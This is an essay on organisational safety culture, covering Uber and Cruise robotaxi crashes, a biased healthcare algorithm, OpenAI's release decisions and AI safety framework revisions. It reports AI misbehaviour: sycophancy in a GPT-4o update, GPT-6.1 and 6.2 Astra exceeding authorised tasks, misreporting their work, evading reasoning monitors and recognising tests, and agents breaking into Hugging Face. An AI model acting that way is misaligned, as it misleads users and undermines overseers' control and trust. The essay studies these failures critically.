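Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber removed the braking delay and allowed the software to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it.

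Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and reported that the car would have avoided Herzberg by starting to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. The result suggests that Uber had fixed the known fault, but it does not show how the software would have handled an unfamiliar one.

Uber also created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, hired experienced safety managers, and let any employee request a suspension of testing. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. Uber made them only after a death, but they went well beyond the usual response at the reactive level of Hudson's scale, where managers blame an individual and rewrite a procedure. The company expected a full safety management system to take until 2024, but it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer,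 in December 2020, so nobody can tell whether the new practices would have lasted.

### Cruise and its regulators

The accident that damaged Cruise happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

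Cruise briefed regulators and other officials the next day. Cruise later acknowledged that its staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Luu, a technology blogger who summarised the later investigation, writes that internet problems stopped Cruise from showing the full video in three meetings. Staff "remained silent" when the video froze, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Some employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the accident, so they emphasised the other driver's role. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit later that month.

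The law firm Quinn Emanuel, investigating on Cruise's behalf, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). It found that Cruise had not intentionally misled regulators (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). It blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated internal processes, a misunderstanding of what regulators required and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. According to Carscoops, the firm also criticised Cruise for failing to gather information from key witnesses and for disbanding its response team soon after the collision.

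Cruise's attitude to regulators was a safety problem as well as a political one. Regulators had to decide whether Cruise's cars should stay on the road, and they needed to know that a car might drag someone it had just hit. By withholding that fact, even unintentionally, Cruise weakened a safeguard that might have protected other people. The case also shows the danger of judging a culture by one practice. In 2018 Cruise had two people in each test car when Uber had cut back to one, but this did not mean it would be open with regulators five years later.

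Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation. In January 2024, Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000, Fortune (2024) reported. California's utilities regulator settled for $112,500 that June. In September, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, over incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000. The law firm and the prosecutors may have applied different standards to different conduct, but the admission describes considerably worse behaviour than the firm's conclusion did.

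Nine senior figures, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, left after the accident, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. The loss of the permit and of public trust probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did, but General Motors' stated reasons were commercial, so the closure is hard to attribute to a weak safety culture alone.

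### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Both cases are in the past, and the surviving companies may manage safety better, but US rules still leave much of that work to them. In 2019, 16 companies had sent NHTSA a voluntary assessment of their own safety, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. In January 2025, it proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety management.

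Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The NTSB began investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, the following month. The recall was a more orderly response than Cruise's in 2023, but it does not show how soon Waymo's staff recognised the problem or how they weighed it against keeping the service running.

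### A healthcare algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

When software gives someone too low a score, neither that person nor the organisation using the software may notice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from specialist nurses. This care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

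Although sick people generally cost more to treat, cost is a poor measure of need when equally sick people receive different amounts of care. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other $7,000 because she struggles to get appointments. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost will put the first patient ahead of the second, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. Among equally sick patients, it is therefore less likely to recommend more care for those who have received less.

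This happened to Black patients at a large teaching hospital, where researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

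Ordinary precautions against bias would not have caught the error. The developer had left race out of the algorithm's data, and the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. A tester who checked whether it predicted cost fairly would have concluded that it did, because the mistake was choosing to predict cost. Finding that mistake required comparing the scores with patients' actual health and asking what the hospital wanted the scores for.

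The study examined a product, not the culture of the organisations that made or bought it, so it does not show whether anyone raised the problem and was ignored. The developer confirmed the result in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. The developer was willing to learn from the warning, but it came from outsiders, after many patients had already missed out on help.

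### Looking for hazards before launch

*Hazard analysis* is a systematic search for the ways a product could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, argue that teams usually examine an AI system's data, model or users separately, and so miss hazards that arise when these interact. They adapted an established method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis to AI and tried it on systems including one that gives early warning of sepsis in premature babies and an automatic insulin injector.

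The Tempe crash can illustrate the steps. An analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The operator controls the car by braking and steering, and gets feedback from the road and the software's alerts. Supervisors control the operator through rules and discipline, and get feedback from the camera footage. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe actions, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and asks how each could happen. The software might suppress braking without alerting the operator, or supervisors might not know that operators are using their phones because nobody watches the footage. For the healthcare algorithm, the analyst would start from the possibility that a very sick patient gets no extra care,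 and would soon ask whether cost is a good measure of sickness.

Few teams seem to have a formal process for analysing hazards. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who build complex systems, advise companies that do, or teach the subject. All eight thought it was important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that their company used and tracked. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets, and one company had refused to pay for specialist software. Another interviewee had tried to introduce a new method, but the company found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

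Responsibility for the work was also often unclear. Some interviewees described dedicated safety teams, while others said that everyone was responsible. At one company where everyone was said to be responsible, colleagues usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Martelaro and colleagues also found that the wish to avoid blame had discouraged organisations from looking for hazards. A consultant complained that some organisations carried out hazard analysis mainly to placate newer employees.

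One company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred. This rewards people for speaking up, but an employee whose warning led colleagues to fix the fault would presumably get nothing.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and they took place before the current boom in products built on large language models. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, and two of those who agreed wanted to see the questions first so they could get approval. The people most willing to talk about risk may well work for organisations that handle it better than average.

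### Who checks the system after launch

Most organisations that sell AI products now build them on a model someone else trained. Engineers call those who do this *downstream developers*. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 of them, surveyed another 86 and classified 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. The table shows how many interviewees mentioned each practice.

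| Practice | Interviewees, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Test the model's safety | 14 |
| Collect safety feedback from users | 9 |
| Trust the model's supplier to follow safe practices | 8 |
| Monitor what goes into and comes out of the model | 7 |
| Study information about the model's risks | 5 |
| Work out who will use the product and what is sensitive for them | 3 |

The figures are rough, because people may follow practices they did not mention. Testing also varied widely in quality. Some interviewees combined automatic scoring with human review, while others asked the model a few random questions and looked at the answers. Collecting users' feedback was the least frequent practice in Gao and colleagues' survey, and about 13 per cent of respondents never did it.

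A small company cannot repeat a frontier developer's tests, so relying on the supplier is reasonable up to a point. But the supplier does not know every way customers will use its model. One interviewee said that published benchmarks often did not match the product's task. The survey respondents complained most strongly about poor safety documentation for models and datasets, and about a lack of people to do the work. A company that relies on the supplier's tests for a new use risks repeating Boeing's mistake with the 737 MAX.

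Responsibility was uneven here too. One interviewee stopped work whenever the legal or compliance team objected. Another said a company could use disclaimers to avoid responsibility for safety failures. A developer said the rule against "untrusted" software libraries was so vague that the team sometimes had to decide what it meant. One small team protected sensitive data only through a verbal agreement not to take certain devices out of the office. Such arrangements may work while the team stays small and everyone remembers them, but they depend on individuals, which is a defining feature of an immature culture.

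The incident reports suggest that developers may worry too little about how people use their products. About 31 per cent of incidents involved irresponsible use, unintended use or excessive reliance on the software, such as dismissing employees on an algorithm's recommendation without human review. Survey respondents rated this the least important of the eight listed concerns, although 81 per cent still called it very or extremely important. Unreliable models were involved in about half of the incidents, and some incidents fell into both groups. These are shares of the incidents people chose to report, so they do not measure how often AI products fail.

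The samples also have limits. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and interviewed 13 of them, along with five people from their own network. The survey respondents came from a paid online panel and described their own conduct. They had reasons to make it sound careful, so the gaps they admitted are more credible than their claims of good practice.

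Evidence about whole organisations is harder to find. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports on nearly 250 Australian organisations that assessed themselves with an online tool sponsored by the National AI Centre, a government body. About 45 per cent had a committee for AI risk or governance, but only 20 per cent had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences, new risks or declining performance once a system was in use. 21 per cent gave the public a way to seek redress for harm.

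Fifth Quadrant is a research firm that sells advice on responsible AI, and the organisations chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent Australian business as a whole. The gap between the share with committees and the share with checks is more informative, because both figures come from the same organisations and most of them had little reason to understate their safeguards. If nobody monitors a system, a committee may not learn that it has started to fail. A further 34 per cent said they planned to introduce monitoring for declining performance.

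## Release decisions under pressure to ship

Before an AI model is used in a product for a hospital or a software company, its developer has to decide that the model is ready. Someone weighs the test results against the planned launch date, then approves the launch or postpones it. The disadvantages of a delay are easy to see, because customers wait and a rival may launch first. The harm that a delay might prevent is uncertain and would mostly fall on people outside the company. Established rules can correct this imbalance, but at a company with an immature safety culture the decision depends on who argues hardest at the time.

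### Where the decision goes wrong

Testing is easy to shorten because it comes near the end, when earlier delays have used up the schedule. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one in every 200 conversations. A team that tests 200 conversations has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If the team has time for only 50, the chance falls to 22 per cent. The shorter test will usually miss the fault, so shortening testing makes the model look safer. A manager who reads "no faults found" needs to know how many conversations the team tested.

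When the results arrive, managers have to compare gains they can measure with risks they often can't. The launch team may have a chart showing that users prefer the new model, while a tester who thinks the model behaves strangely may have only a few examples and a bad feeling. She could design a new test to measure the behaviour, but that takes time. If the managers count only what has been measured, they treat the risk she is concerned about as zero.

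If a launch goes ahead by default, testers who want to stop it must show that the model is dangerous, whereas a launch that waits by default requires the launch team to show that the model is safe enough. When the evidence is thin, neither side can prove its case, so the default decides whether the model is released. Organisations can address this by agreeing in advance, as companies do with error budgets, what evidence a launch requires and what kind of doubt is enough to stop it.

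### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

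The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

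The table shows what OpenAI knew before the launch. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions. An A/B test gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users'.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
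| Spot checks by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether users liked the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Excessive agreement and flattery | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This wording suggests that launching was the default and that the testers had to justify stopping it. The company launched the update because users who had tried the model responded well, and it later described this decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the human checks.

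The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy. It measured users' approval, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn those same ratings. A sycophantic model would do well on this test because people enjoy flattery. The favourable result should therefore have counted for little against the testers' unease.

The testers' warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. But the warning would have been easy to investigate. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. Spending a few more days collecting the conversations that had bothered the testers might have revealed the sycophancy.

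OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline or a competitor, so the case is stronger evidence of misplaced trust in metrics than of commercial pressure. Pressure may still affect which metrics a company trusts.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, have volunteers test some models before launch, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

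OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative evidence addressed the cause of the mistake, whereas a sycophancy test alone would have caught only a repeat of the same fault. In a post on 3 December 2026, covered in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI later explained that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise the tests and adjust their answers. The company now combines these tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour.

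### Launches without a timely safety report

OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Companies also launched entire models without system cards that year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and a spokesperson said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

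xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

None of these replies is fully satisfying. Google's label did little to limit the risk, because the public could already use the model. OpenAI reasonably argued that a model weaker than its existing ones creates fewer new dangers, but the GPT-4o update later that month was harmful without any leap in capability. xAI may well have run the tests, as Hendrycks said, but customers who adopted Grok 4 in July had no results to consult. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had finished its tests, found something awkward or not written up the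 results.

Some later reports have been prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* is dated 3 September 2026, the day the company began rolling out the model. A prompt report helps outsiders, but it may do little to change the decision it describes. The Astra report's lead writer resigned a month later because he thought OpenAI was not being careful enough.

### Robinson's argument

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He mainly criticised *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening its safeguards afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)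 quotes his central claim that this approach by its nature "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable.

Robinson attributes the practice to confidence. He argues that people who have succeeded by moving fast begin with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (quoted in Mint). They then learn about a hazard only after it has caused trouble. This is tolerable while the trouble is small, but a sufficiently capable system could cause irreversible harm, leaving no chance to fix the problem in a later version.

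Robinson's argument depends on the failure rate falling faster than the harm from each failure grows. Suppose a developer makes 12 launches in a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is 72 per cent, and the expected number is 1.2. Now suppose the developer learns enough to halve the failure rate, while more capable models make each failure ten times as harmful. The chance of at least one failure falls to 46 per cent and the expected number to 0.6, but the expected harm becomes five times as large. Iterative deployment can therefore make releases more reliable and still leave the public worse off. Robinson's experience, though extensive, does not measure how quickly either the failure rate or the harm per failure changes.

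Robinson wants developers to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error cannot cause a disaster. They would need to hire people who know how to do this. He writes that, as far as he knows, he never met an OpenAI colleague with experience in keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as asking for "something much closer to perfection the first time".

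He also wants new science before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. Developers need to know that a model will make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he does not think they can learn this by putting more effort into current methods. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he described alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend, as a science problem rather than an engineering one.

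The comparison with older industries has limits, because they also developed partly by trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that nuclear engineers and airlines learned many of their rules from disasters. Robinson could reply that AI companies should use those lessons instead of relearning them through new disasters. A culture that rushes could also weaken all the extra layers of safety at once.

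One of Robinson's main examples does not fit an argument about releases well. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, so postponing a launch would not have prevented the breach. It does support his broader complaint that the company discovers hazards by running into them.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Mint adds that OpenAI was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the rollout of GPT-6 Astra, had also classified the model as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many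 well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and required stronger safeguards before release.

This is a fair answer to the suggestion that OpenAI relies on trial and error alone. It is a less convincing answer to the complaint about expertise, because a company can pause without knowing how a nuclear operator would use the time.

Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes online comments demanding that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Robinson's wealth might explain why he could afford to leave, but it is irrelevant to whether failures grow with capability.

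### Learning from users or shipping known flaws

The essay prompted an argument about what iterative deployment had been for. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, agreed with Robinson and regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it might have made sense briefly in the era of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In posts collected on thezvi, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Brundage accepts that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but he objects when they ship known flaws in a way that speeds up shipping without speeding up learning.

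The GPT-4o update falls between these cases. OpenAI did not know that the model was sycophantic, but some of its testers knew that something was off. The release revealed the problem within two days. A trial with a few thousand volunteers, and questions designed to find out what had bothered the testers, might also have revealed it. Learning is a poor reason for a large release when developers could learn the same thing from a smaller one.

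An OpenAI employee who posts under the name "roon" told Brundage that he had nothing to regret. Roon called iterative deployment "a massive success" and argued that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry would have learned this through iterative deployment. Real use exposes faults that tests miss, and a company that kept its models secret until they were very powerful might get its first warning too late. But this defence holds only if developers act on the warning, and success with weaker models is little evidence that a stronger one won't fail in a way nobody can undo. Brundage replied that people use the term for many different things. He did not regret getting some real-world experience, but thought he should have foreseen that companies would treat the phrase as a licence to be sloppy.

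Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, took a position between them. He called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" because professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI. Unlike Robinson's harsher readers, he thought the practices of a year earlier had worked for the models of that time but were now inadequate. His agreement carries some weight because he knew both Robinson and the company. He described Robinson as sober and not ideological.

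Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson about OpenAI but thinks Robinson asks for too little. He argues that nuclear-style practice would deal with ordinary hazards, such as a misconfigured system or an employee's mistake, but would not be enough for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. He writes that Robinson wants what the industry needed six months ago, not what it will need six months from now.

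Robinson and Mowshowitz disagree less than this suggests. Reactor engineers can plan layers of protection because they understand a good deal about how reactors fail. Nobody understands large AI models nearly as well, and Robinson calls for new science to fill that gap. The two differ mainly over how far the danger extends, and present evidence cannot settle what would contain a system that does not yet exist. Better engineering would still reduce the more familiar failures, even if Mowshowitz is right about the rest.

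### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. This is the best evidence against the claim that OpenAI always ships. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and had sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off and concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

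The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Persistence is a selling point, but here it did not outweigh the safety findings. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update that deception and unreliability could block a launch.

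The decision did more commercial harm because it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an obvious occasion for presenting a new flagship. But the harm was limited, because customers could still get new models. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained on sale. According to its list of releases, OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol on the day of the conference, advertising "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price.

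The circumstances also made caution easier. OpenAI had spent the summer disclosing incidents in which its models escaped their restrictions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just endorsed a call to slow down. A company at the reactive level of Hudson's scale may become careful for a while after harm occurs. However, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of test findings, not because customers had been injured, which counts against reading the decision as reactive.

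The GPT-4o decision in 2025 was harder in one respect, because managers had good scores and a few uneasy testers, whereas with GPT-6.1 Astra they had measured regressions. Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Shelving the model shows that bad scores can stop a launch at OpenAI, but not that a tester's doubts can stop one when the scores are good.

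Jain also said that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. She wanted development inside the company to be safe too. A high bar for release cannot protect outsiders from a model that escapes during testing.

### The replacement, and the pressure from rivals

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day and quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more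 signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

The weakness in reporting matters because OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how it described its work to users. The two faults may differ greatly in severity, since leaving out an obstacle could mean anything from not mentioning that a file would not open to concealing that the main task had failed. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring, tightened access to the model's less restricted versions, and disclosed the regressions. Mowshowitz credits the company for its candour but doubts that its safeguards would be enough when they mattered most.

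Brundage's distinction applies here too. OpenAI knew about these weaknesses before it shipped the model, so it could not say that it needed the release to discover them. It could reasonably argue that every model has known weaknesses and these were acceptable with the new safeguards. In doing so, it would be judging risk on the public's behalf. Outsiders would need to see both models' scores on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had applied the same safety standard as in September.

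OpenAI was under clear commercial pressure when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition between OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until the following year.

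These facts establish that the company had a motive to launch, but not that the motive decided the date. A company seeking investors wants to show them a strong product but also has reason to avoid a scandal. OpenAI's list of releases offers more support for Robinson's remark that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Between 3 September and 17 November it introduced GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, an image generator, and the two GPT-6.2 models. Some of these were smaller or cheaper versions that may have needed less scrutiny, but someone still had to decide that each had been tested enough, usually with another launch weeks away.

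## How safety commitments loosen over time

When a company departs from a safety standard and nothing bad happens, the next departure is easier to justify. People may come to treat the relaxed standard as normal and judge later decisions against it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It could also explain how an AI developer's safety framework weakens over several revisions that each seem reasonable at the time.

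### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot exhaust had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended postponing it. NASA's managers objected until Thiokol's managers approved the launch, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer.

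Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the Challenger launch was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct, although many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, which has the same title, she found that nobody had broken the rules. The mistake came from how NASA had dealt with damaged O-rings on earlier flights.

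For years, whenever a sign of danger appeared in the space shuttle, NASA officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers also tried repairs, such as a heat-resistant putty, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. At each review, NASA compared new seal damage with the damage it had accepted last time, and no longer with the original design, in which the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

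The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, put more weight on schedule pressure. He wrote that NASA altered its safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that flights could leave on time. His explanation is compatible with Vaughan's, because a deadline can affect which arguments people sincerely find convincing.

Feynman also objected to treating past flights as proof of safety. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have been only 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure after those flights. NASA eventually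 lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

Engineers also follow these steps when they correctly learn that an anomaly is harmless. Feynman distinguished the two cases by whether the engineers understood the anomaly's cause. NASA did not understand the erosion, so it could not know how much worse the next case might be.

### Rasmussen's model

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published a model that explains why safety standards tend to loosen. In the model, an organisation operates within three limits. It goes out of business if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to keep the organisation in business, and staff find easier ways to work to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures push the organisation towards an accident.

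The limit of safe operation is harder to see than the limits on cost and workload. Managers see those two every week in budgets and overtime, but they may not find out where the safety limit is until they have crossed it. At an AI developer, the cost pressure comes largely from rivals, and the workload includes the safety tests themselves. Regulators and safety staff can push back against these pressures. The model describes a tendency, however, and cannot be used to predict how fast a particular company will drift or how close it already is to an accident.

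A written safety framework should slow this drift because the company decides what is safe before it is under pressure to launch, though the company can also rewrite the framework.

### Five revisions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

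The table draws on the record of earlier changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For other companies, it uses *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which compared successive versions while assessing the frameworks of twelve developers.

| Revision | Old commitment | New commitment | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
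| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reassess a model after three months of improvements | Reassess it after six months | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Guard against model theft by insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
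| xAI, August 2025 | Have outside experts test safeguards | May give outside experts unredacted documents | No clear reason found |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | No provision for comparing its risks with competitors' | May justify a launch by how little risk it adds to competitors' | No clear reason found |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Follow its own plans; go further only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead | A company that pauses alone could leave less careful rivals to set the pace |

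The 2024 revision followed four departures from Anthropic's first policy, which the company disclosed in its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). One was a round of evaluations that it finished three days late. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and responded to three of them partly by changing or clarifying the policy. It missed a deadline, saw no harm and then doubled the time allowed, much as NASA adjusted its expectations to fit the last flight, even though a three-day delay matters little and a longer interval may well produce better tests.

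The May 2025 revision came in the month that Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the restrictions than through theft of the model. This may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it had to start meeting it, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the deadline prompted the argument.

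### The dropped pledge to pause

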